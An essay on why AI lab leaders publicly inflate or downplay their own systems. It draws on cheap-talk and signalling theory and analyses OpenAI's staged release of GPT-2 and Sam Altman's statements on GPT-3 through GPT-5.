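# Why AI lab leaders publicly downplay or inflate their own systems

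## What counts as downplaying or inflating, and the explanations on offer

Lab leaders are the founders, chief executives and senior scientists who speak for the companies that train the leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors and governments act on these leaders' statements about their own systems, which often conflict. In January 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in his blog post *Reflections* (2025) that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Two weeks later, after rumours spread on the social network X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he wrote there: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it". He told fans to cut their expectations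 "100x", as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (2025).

### Measuring a statement against the speaker's evidence

A speaker inflates a system by saying that it does, or will soon do, more than the speaker's evidence supports, and downplays it by saying that it does, or will soon do, less. Both definitions depend on the evidence the speaker had at the time, not on how things turned out.

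Writers on AI hype have used other standards. The philosopher Placani, quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), describes hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which compares the claim with the system itself. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) counts any performance claim as hype unless it is supported by a proof or by reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment. That is a good standard for published claims, but under it a lab leader whose unpublished tests fully back a boast would be hyping, though not inflating in the sense used here.

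Outcomes don't determine whether a claim was inflated or downplayed, because an honest forecast can miss. Suppose a lab leader's evidence supports a 70% chance that a model will pass some examination by December, and the leader says so. Such forecasts fail three times in ten, and a failure is no sign of bad faith. If ten out of ten came true, the speaker was probably downplaying, because accurate 70% forecasts would produce that run less than 3% of the time. A leader who announces a certainty when the evidence supports a 20% chance has inflated, even if the model then passes. A single miss proves little. A long run of misses in the same direction counts for more, though an honest optimist could produce one as easily as someone who exaggerates on purpose.

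Lab leaders also underestimate their systems. According to Altman, OpenAI built ChatGPT as a demonstration, and the company had always expected some tipping point for AI without knowing what it would be. "To our surprise, it turned out to be this," he wrote. He was recalling this two years later, but anyone at OpenAI who called ChatGPT a modest demo in November 2022 could have been reporting the evidence faithfully.

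This definition is hard to apply because the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders see the statement and, eventually, the outcome. They have to reconstruct what happened in between from published tests, internal documents that become public and the testimony of former employees.

### Capability claims, forecasts and danger claims

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do now, such as write working software or pass a law exam. Outsiders can in principle test it if they have the same version of the model with the same settings and the company has not hand-picked the examples.

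A forecast is a statement about what AI will do by some date. It can be tested only by waiting, and only if the speaker named both a date and an event that everyone would recognise. In a clip that opens Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI might be smarter than any human "by the end of this year" and would be "no later than next year", but he did not say what would show that this had happened. Forecasts of AGI have the same problem, because there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI has historically defined AGI, TIME reported, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Yet Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial threshold of at least $100 billion in profits. A very popular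 chatbot could meet that threshold without coming close to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

A danger claim is a statement that the speaker's own system is, or will become, hazardous. Part of it is usually a claim of another kind. For example, "this model can break into computer networks" is a capability claim, and "its successor could escape our control" is a forecast. Danger claims are still hard to check. The company may have good reason to keep the details of a hazardous test secret, so it asks outsiders to trust the claims they are least able to check. And if the company takes a precaution and no harm follows, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the danger was imaginary or the precaution worked. A danger claim is also a boast, since a system has to be powerful to be that dangerous.

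### Six explanations and the people listening

Observers explain the conflicting statements in six ways. One is credibility management, which means shaping statements to protect a reputation for being right. Lab leaders admit limits early because overselling one model makes the next harder to sell. The need to attract investors and customers mostly encourages inflated claims, because large promises bring in money and AI development is expensive. Altman wrote that OpenAI had begun with no idea it would need "such a crazy amount of capital". Regulatory positioning, or speaking to influence which rules governments make and whom they burden, can lead to either downplaying or inflating. Alarm about future systems may bring rules that a large company can afford and a small one cannot, while reassurance about present systems may bring no rules at all. Recruiting also encourages inflated claims,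 because the few researchers who can build leading models choose their employer, and many want to work where they think the breakthrough will come.

Sincere belief can explain bold claims without any ulterior motive. Founders are a self-selected group, since people who thought AGI impossible would have started a different sort of company. In *From the AI company storybook*, a sceptical blog post about the tales AI companies tell, Dahlgren recalls that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, used to chant "Feel the AGI" at company parties. He was chanting to staff, which fits both real conviction and an effort to raise morale. Leaders may also be sincerely uncertain, and honestly report beliefs that later change or turn out wrong. Evidence inside a lab can change with each training run, so someone who reports it faithfully will sometimes contradict what they said a month before.

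More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. Someone can believe that AGI is close and also use that belief to raise money.

The same statement also reaches several audiences. Suppose a lab leader announces that next year's model will do most of a software engineer's work. Customers hear a reason to sign up, or to wait a year for the new model. Investors hear that the market is large. Recruits hear that the company thinks it is ahead, and perhaps that their profession won't last long. Regulators think of unemployment. Rivals hear a target to match and order more chips. The press puts the claim in a headline, and everyone else reads it without its qualifications.

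### When talk carries information

Most of what lab leaders say is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements the speaker loses nothing by making, whether true or false. Cheap talk can still inform, depending on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the assumption that ordinary talk generally leads people to a good outcome and the opposite assumption that nobody should ever believe it.

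*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows something and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender in equilibrium never reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it. For example, suppose a lab leader knows a model's strength on a scale from 0 to 100, the public considers every value equally likely, and the leader wants the public to think the model is 10 points stronger than it is. Exact figures cannot work, because if the public believed them, the leader would add 10, and the public would soon stop believing them. Two vague words can work, if the leader says "modest" below 30 and "strong" above it. The public then guesses the middle of the range, which is 15 for "modest" and 65 for "strong". If the model is at exactly 30, the leader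 wants the public to guess 40, and both words miss by 25. For a weaker model, "modest" brings the guess closer to what the leader wants, and for a stronger one, "strong" does, so the leader gains nothing by lying and the public can believe the words.

If the lab leader wants to exaggerate by 20 points, the dividing line drops to 10 and "strong" covers nine models in ten, so hearing it tells the public very little. At 25 points or more, no choice of words carries any information. Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) give the limiting case, in which a sender who wants the same reaction whatever the truth can tell the receiver nothing.

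Lab leaders are rarely that single-minded, because their audiences want different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a speaker can be more truthful with one audience when another is listening. For example, a firm may want to look rich to its bank and poor to its trade union, but it can tell each a convenient story only in private. Similarly, a lab leader may want to look formidable to investors and harmless to regulators, so public remarks may deserve more belief than a private sales pitch. This check fails when a leader wants to give both audiences the same impression, as is often the case with investors and recruits.

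A costly signal is an act or statement that would be too expensive to make if it were untrue. Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, the employer cannot tell which is which, and schooling teaches nothing useful. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't enrol, while more productive workers spend 0.75 for the same gain and do. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their schooling.

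A signal works when a sender who is faking it loses more than an honest one, so a large loss alone is not enough. A company that holds back a model gives up sales. If the model is dangerous, holding it back also avoids lawsuits and blame, so the company loses less on balance than one holding back a harmless model. That difference disappears if the company lacked the computers to serve many customers anyway, or if the mystery around the model brings in more business than the sales would have.

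Silence can be informative too, when the speaker holds evidence that can be hidden but not faked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of work to Grossman and to Paul Milgrom, both in 1981. For example, suppose ten companies' models have scored from 1 to 10 on a safety test, one company to each score. If customers assume that a company that publishes nothing has an average score, 5.5, then every company with 6 or more will publish. Customers now know that the silent companies scored 5 or less, 3 on average, so those with 5 and 4 publish as well. This repeats until only the company with the lowest score is silent, and customers can infer its score. In practice the process often stops early, because customers may not know whether a company ran the test, or because publishing may help rivals. Good scores can then stay hidden alongside the bad ones.

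Even when a lab leader has given up nothing and shown no evidence, listeners tend to trust a statement against interest, one that harms the speaker's own position, because few people invent those. Modest remarks about one's own product look like such statements, but accounting research gives a reason to be careful. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), by Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki, examines stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Analysts tend to start too high and then lower their forecasts until the company can beat them. For example, they might expect $1.10 a share at the start of the year and $0.98 by the time the company reports $1.00. The company then appears to have done well, though it earned less than analysts expected in January. The pattern was strongest where the company or its insiders sold shares after the announcement, when a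 pleasant surprise is most profitable. The link with share sales is only a correlation, and the study doesn't show what managers told analysts in private, but it does illustrate how downplaying can serve the speaker. Expectation management means lowering or raising what an audience expects so that the later result compares well with it. A lab leader with a product launch coming up has the same opportunity.

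### Promises that bring in resources

These models assume that listeners think hard about the speaker's motives. Research on hype looks at what happens when money and attention move before anyone can check the claims. *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that start-up investors explicitly urge founders to describe their product in the most ambitious terms to survive competitive funding rounds.

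Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI takes this further, into "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation that are too distant and vague to check now and that keep investment coming for longer than an ordinary product craze would. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as its stated purpose. The idea fits undated promises better than the dated forecasts in the same paper, such as the statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", which can be checked when that year comes. Belsunces Gonçalves also attributes the shifting of AGI dates to funding cycles and competition. Comparing the forecasts with the timing of funding rounds could test this, but the paper is theoretical and argues from quotations.

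*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), on ChatGPT, is the most detailed study of a single case. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, the public remarks of 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Four elements recur: companies present a text predictor as a source of knowledge, people panic over the chatbots' uncanny behaviour, the press portrays a battle between technology giants, and famous figures predict salvation or apocalypse. Lab leaders supplied only part of this. The newspaper used battle language more than the chief executives did, and Sundar Pichai of Google told it that the word "race" sometimes worried him.

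Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, Bareis describes the people who drive hype as indifferent to whether what they say is true, rather than lying. That would be a seventh explanation, different from deceit and sincere belief, but public texts cannot establish it, since an indifferent speaker and a convinced one may write the same sentence. Bareis's definition of hype also includes the word "implausible", so it assumes that the promises are exaggerated. Some of them look less exaggerated now that later systems have passed several of the limits he describes.

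Critics can also add to the hype. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech according to Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that both depends on hype and feeds it. Sharma's *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives an example from emotion recognition, software that is supposed to read feelings from faces. Senator Jeff Merkley warned that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The science behind the software is weak, so he was crediting it with an ability it lacks, which could help its makers sell it to employers and police forces. Sharma wants critics to ask first whether a system does what its maker claims.

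Bareis goes further and advises denying such speakers a platform, since even hostile attention helps them. That advice is harmful when the speaker is right. Merkley's warning backfired because the software could not do what he feared. If the software had been that capable, ignoring him would have left the dissidents exposed.

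## GPT-2, 2019: a model withheld as too dangerous

OpenAI first became known for warning that one of its own systems could be dangerous in February 2019, when it was still a small non-profit research lab. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next word in a text. After training on 8 million web pages, GPT-2 could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs. When OpenAI's staff typed in two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model added a biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, and a valley with a natural fountain. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

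AI researchers at the time expected one another to publish their models for anyone to download. OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses its staff could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI also admitted that only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called the decision to withhold the larger models an experiment, and wrote "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

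The phrase "too dangerous" does not appear in that post. It came from headlines such as *Wired*'s "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". But OpenAI contributed to that coverage. The Next Web reported that the lab had briefed selected journalists by email under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so their stories all came out on the same day. The email mixed news of one model with the ethics of releasing AI models in general. After most readers had come away with a much stronger claim, OpenAI's representatives explained that they did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but were not sure it was safe, and that their concern was with text generators as a class.

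### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Academic researchers in language and AI reacted badly. The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarized their view that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the affair a "win-win-win for OpenAI" in a tweet that Packt Hub collected. He wrote that the work was good, that withholding it made it look even better while preventing anyone from replicating it, and that the lab got to talk about saving the world. Matt Gardner, another researcher, complained that journalists had seen results from the large model early, while no researcher he knew of had.

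Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, made the fullest accusation of publicity-seeking in a blog post carried by Zeus News. He thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that any of tens of equally strong labs might have produced within a month or two, so he could not see what withholding it would achieve. He accepted that the fake articles might have alarmed OpenAI's staff, but thought the lab habitually used its blog to push immature work into the news, often by playing up the safety angle.

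OpenAI had partly answered Lipton in its announcement. It wrote that other researchers could reproduce the model, but that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. That is a coherent reason for a delay, but it depends on the model being a real advance over what others already had, which Lipton denied.

Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers to explain why the two sides talked past each other. Staged release makes sense only for a new and powerful ability, which is also what earns researchers scientific credit. OpenAI could not warn about GPT-2 without appearing to claim a breakthrough, and university researchers already resented how much credit company labs received. On this account, the warning would have sounded like a boast whatever OpenAI's motive, so the reaction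 is poor evidence of that motive.

Other critics were more concerned about access than publicity. On a panel that VentureBeat covered, Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, said that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from replicating it. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad, and that the lab was considering giving vetted researchers access. Later that spring, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, to write fake news. The team also held back its largest versions, but sent them to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, who led the project, told Shevlane that the greater danger was leaving defenders with nothing to study.

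The third complaint was that the model was too weak to be a threat. In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter asking the lab to publish, Hugh Zhang pointed out that the unicorns in the showcase story had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He argued that none of the samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. He corrected part of his case after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him he had linked to the wrong samples, as the raw ones were much closer to the showcased ones than he had thought. Zhang also argued that people protect themselves from deceptive tools by knowing about them, as they do with Photoshop. This argument partly favours OpenAI, since the alarming headlines told far more people about machine-written text than a routine release would have. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media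 had never been so easy to produce and that people had never been so dependent on social media for the truth.

The EFF, a digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI announced the decision, whether or not the decision was right, and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without evidence. Five years later, Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director at the time, conceded much of this point in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that the staff had not run enough experiments to justify each misuse they named. For example, they had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had tested nothing on impersonation. Some of the warnings were therefore inflated relative to OpenAI's own evidence, though the staff had presented them as possibilities.

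OpenAI mainly defended withholding GPT-2 as a trial of disclosure norms, an argument that did not depend on the model being dangerous. The norms were modelled on computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software maker before they tell the public. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that withholding the model mattered both because of possible misuse and as "a symbolic thing". Cameron said that if labs did not start changing their publishing habits while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important.

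### What nine months of evidence showed

In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release" and published the second of four sizes. The third followed in August and the full model in November.

| Version (parameters) | Published | Mean credibility score, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | not tested |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
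| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The scores come from a study that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran for OpenAI, included in the lab's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Each model generated 300 news stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The researchers used a program to remove stray text such as advertisements, but did not pick out the best stories. They then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

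A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average answer of about 3 out of 4. The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though 19 readers gave the full model's stories top marks on all three counts, compared with 14 for the next size down. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none suggested that the author was a machine. In an earlier experiment, in which a person had selected the most readable outputs, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found real *New York Times* articles credible.

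In August, OpenAI wrote that the early findings made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, in the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version. In November, it wrote that the new scores made it more inclined to publish the full model, since that model was barely more convincing than the previous one. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the previous model was public only because OpenAI had released it three months earlier. A lab that always compares a new model with its own last release can justify releasing almost any level of capability in small steps.

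In November, OpenAI concluded, "We've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far." Its staff had monitored public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, most of whom had little technical understanding, but this discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, so the warning seems to have drawn the interest. They later saw some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code.

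OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring had limits. Its staff could not see what skilled criminal groups or governments were doing in private, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Only the smaller versions had been released, so the absence of misuse could not show that holding back the largest had been unnecessary. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also showed that the model could be used for harm. They trained GPT-2 further on extremist writings (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology.

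As the critics had predicted, competitors could undo the precaution by replicating GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Shevlane estimates that training a copy cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in rented computing, which a team at Google's cloud service was keen to supply free. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica partly to show that they could. Shevlane puts the real delay at about four to seven months and calls the staged release a partial success.

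Some groups did cooperate. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) mentions Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, as one of the early critics. Yet when Salesforce released its own large language model in 2019, it also published an analysis of the social implications.

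### What OpenAI gained and lost

Withholding GPT-2 was a weak signal of OpenAI's sincerity, because the lab had no product to sell and so lost no revenue. The decision did hurt its standing among researchers, as the staff had expected. Cameron told Shevlane that they "weren't naive" about how badly it would go. If they had wanted only the admiration of other scientists, they would have launched the model differently.

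The lab did well with everyone else. In August, MIT Technology Review wrote that GPT-2 had catapulted OpenAI into public view. The lab had testified in Congress about synthetic media in June. Both the February and the November posts ended by mentioning that OpenAI was hiring. On 11 March 2019, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, in which first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

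The timing fits the investor explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI must have been planning its new structure while it planned the launch, and fame is useful to a lab about to raise money. Staff told Shevlane that their motives were concern about misuse, symbolism and competition for the public conversation. In January 2019 Google researchers had published a blog post on a related model and listed long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release such systems in the normal way, and Cameron recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." Influence over the conversation could serve a sincere safety worry and the lab's prestige equally well. The evidence for regulatory positioning is weaker. In the February post OpenAI's staff asked governments to consider monitoring AI's progress and effects, and in a footnote they suggested that politicians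 consider penalties for misusing such systems. Neither measure would have burdened OpenAI's rivals more than OpenAI.

### What the people involved have said since

Clark, who had left to help found Anthropic, came closest to a retraction. He wrote in 2024 that all the misuses on the list did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and less seriously than he had expected. He thought the staff had erred by asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, when very few organisations had OpenAI's skills and resources. Large-scale abuse came only with tools that anyone could use. He also suspected that simply releasing the model would have led to fewer copies, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the lab wrong. He did not concede that the launch was marketing. His account was not wholly against his interest, because it supported his argument in 2024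 against strict AI rules, such as licences to develop models.

By 2024, GPT-2 was obsolete. Clark estimated that training it had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of a model of that class at around $20.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, in a 2025 safety document, treated the GPT-2 worries as overblown, an account that suits a company releasing products quickly. The document blamed the worries partly on staff who had expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap and saw excessive caution as good practice for it. Brundage, who had since left the company, accused it of rewriting history. He said the release had been gradual, with lessons shared at each step, which was the approach OpenAI now recommended. The record from 2019 supports him on the method, but OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" only in May.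 In February it had promised only to discuss the matter again in six months.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the sincerity of another signatory of the February post, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In 2013, before OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei was already debating whether superintelligent machines might destroy humanity. By Alexander's account, he constantly insisted while at OpenAI that the lab's work was too dangerous to release. Commercial interest can't easily explain a belief he held before he had any such interest. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its own model, Claude Mythos, for four months. But Amodei's early fears concerned machines far more capable than GPT-2, while the danger OpenAI described to the press in 2019 was spam and fake news. Given his record, he probably meant the warning, but that doesn't explain why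 the lab chose to deliver it through an embargoed press campaign.

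## Sam Altman on GPT-3 to GPT-5, 2020 to 2025

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time Altman, the lab's chief executive, tried to calm the excitement, tweeting in July 2020 that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". He thanked people for their compliments, but wrote that "it still has serious weaknesses and sometimes makes very silly mistakes". Mind Matters (2020) quotes the tweet from a 20 July article in The Independent, which also mentioned people who thought GPT-3 was showing self-awareness.

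Between 2020 and 2025, Altman called OpenAI's models embarrassing, frightening and as good as an expert with a PhD. Because the speaker and the company stay the same, his remarks are a good test of whether a lab leader's tone changes with the company's needs.

### Low expectations for GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

In July 2020 OpenAI was running a private trial of its API, which lets other people's software send text to the model and get an answer back. Access was free until mid-August, but Synced (2020) reported that applicants had to join a waiting list. Trial users posted a spreadsheet function, an advertisement generator and a comedy sketch writer, and people without access judged GPT-3 by those examples, so Altman's correction was fair. He also had little to lose by making it, as the trial users were not yet paying.

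OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman announced it as "an early demo" and "very much a research release" (Willison, 2025). On 10 December, when the chatbot was already a sensation, he called it "incredibly limited", yet good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness". "It's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now," he added, in a thread reproduced in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO admits ChatGPT risks*. He was more optimistic about the technology in general. In another tweet, quoted in the explainer *What is ChatGPT and why does it matter*, he wrote that ChatGPT was "obviously not close" to AGI, but he also mocked people who thought the approach had little further to go and told them to "trust the exponential".

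The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important things* suggested that Altman's caution might be false modesty or clever expectation management, "but it is also the truth". Programmers had already found that many of ChatGPT's answers looked right and were wrong. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said of ChatGPT to Forbes two months later, "None of us were that enamored by it". By then the story of an accidental hit flattered the company, but it matches what Altman had written on launch day. On this evidence, he was not downplaying ChatGPT.

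The case of GPT-4 is less clear. At an event in San Francisco in January 2023, Altman said of the rumours about it that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be", and that OpenAI did not have an actual AGI (Fortune, 2023). According to Tech Monitor, one rumour was that the model had more than 100 trillion parameters, over 500 times as many as GPT-3. He was right to deny that, but most people were not disappointed. When GPT-4 came out in March, it "far outpaced rivals", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5*. OpenAI later disclosed that it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Altman had known for months how strong it was. He could argue that he was talking to people who expected AGI, which GPT-4 was not.

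He kept up this tone after the launch. In June 2023 he told an audience in India that AI was "wildly overhyped in the short term", according to Fortune (2023).

### Criticising GPT-4 and promising GPT-5 in 2024

At Davos in January 2024, Altman told journalists that GPT-5 "will be okay", and said in another interview there that it would be much smarter than earlier models. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, accused him of playing both sides by raising expectations and then lowering them when enthusiasm got out of hand. Its writer could not tell, as outsiders usually cannot, whether Altman was softening his tone because the hype was too high or because the results were too low. A reader suggested a third possibility, that a modest GPT-5 was less likely to provoke another campaign to pause AI development.

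In March 2024 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks". The full remark, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, is milder than the headlines it produced. Altman said that his job was to live a few years in the future, where today's tools would look poor, and that he did not want to downplay or overstate GPT-4. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* that Altman expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Two weeks before the interview, Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat GPT-4 on standard tests. A company has less to lose by criticising its own product once a rival has caught up with it, and more to gain by talking about the next one.

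Fridman also asked about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project on reasoning. Altman said the company was not ready to talk about it, and about better reasoning in general he said, "We haven't cracked the code yet." Six months later OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Six months is a short time to develop such a model, so the lab probably had encouraging results by March. Altman may have been downplaying them, or he may have thought early results didn't amount to cracking the code.

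Speaking at Stanford in spring 2024, Altman called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best" and GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again". He was answering a question about whether OpenAI's finances worried him, as Stanford eCorner's clip *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024) shows. He said he didn't care whether the company burned $500 million a year or $50 billion, so long as it created far more value. Though insulting his own products seems to go against his interest, it makes the spending easier to justify because it suggests that the models have more room to improve. In the same talk he claimed "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4, as quoted in Maginative's *A Conversation with Sam Altman on the Possibilities of AI*.

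### "A few thousand days" and "100x"

Altman raised expectations much further on 23 September 2024, when he wrote on his blog, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)," meaning AI vastly smarter than humans. He added that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 nearly fourteen. With both hedges, Altman commits to very little, and the sentence is hard to call inflated. Many readers took it as a stronger claim. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* converted a single thousand days into 2.7 years and said this was much sooner than most experts expected. OpenAI had released o1 eleven days before the post, and nine days after the post it announced that it had raised $6.6 billion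 at a valuation of $157 billion.

In November he told Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that "We basically know what to go do" to reach AGI, a remark collected in Lockwood's notes on AI forecasts. He wrote the better-known version, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", in his blog post of early January 2025. The post grew out of a Bloomberg interview that, according to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI's own public relations team had suggested. The company therefore chose the timing, shortly after it had announced o3, the successor to o1. Altman also wrote in the post that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users and that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

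His instruction on 20 January to cut expectations "100x" does not strictly contradict this, because a company can know how to build something it has not yet built. But OpenAI had helped to create the rumours he was denying. Its staff had been posting teasers about the new reasoning models, Nolan reported, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had suggested that the company might be close to AI that could automate AI research. Three days before Altman's post, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had complained of "vague AI hype" and pointed to the many unsolved research problems. Brown's post makes it more likely that Altman's correction reflected what people inside the lab thought.

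### The launch of GPT-5

On 12 February 2025 Altman promised to simplify OpenAI's products, which made customers choose from a long menu of models. He wrote, "We hate the model picker as much as you do" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 was to replace the menu.

He both raised and lowered expectations in the weeks before the launch. On 19 July he announced that an experimental OpenAI model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. He wrote that he wanted "to set accurate expectations" and warned that GPT-5 was a different model and that OpenAI would not release anything with that level of ability for many months. The warning was useful and specific, but it also implied that OpenAI had something better in reserve, as a writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, inferred at once.

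Days later, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he said that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he could not answer himself, and that he had felt "useless relative to the AI", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Big GPT-5 Upgrade For ChatGPT Set For August Release*. He also spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask, "What have we done?", and compared the work to the Manhattan Project, as Windows Central reported. The anecdote may well be true, but it covers only one question, chosen by the head of the company selling the model. The Manhattan Project comparison implied that the work was dangerous without specifying a danger, so no one could test it.

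OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The day before, Altman told journalists that it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic." On the livestream he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", according to a transcript on Coconote. He also told reporters that it was the best model in the world for coding, writing and health care knowledge, though Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*, noted that he was quick to say it was not AGI.

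OpenAI published evidence against Altman's PhD claim on the same day. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported that GPT-5, when using its slower reasoning mode, was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases" on tasks from more than 40 occupations. That was a strong result for 2025, but the figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model equal to the experts would have scored above half. The tasks also came from particular jobs such as law, logistics and sales, while Altman had said "anything". He claimed more than his company's tests supported, which makes this the clearest case of inflation among his remarks on a finished model.

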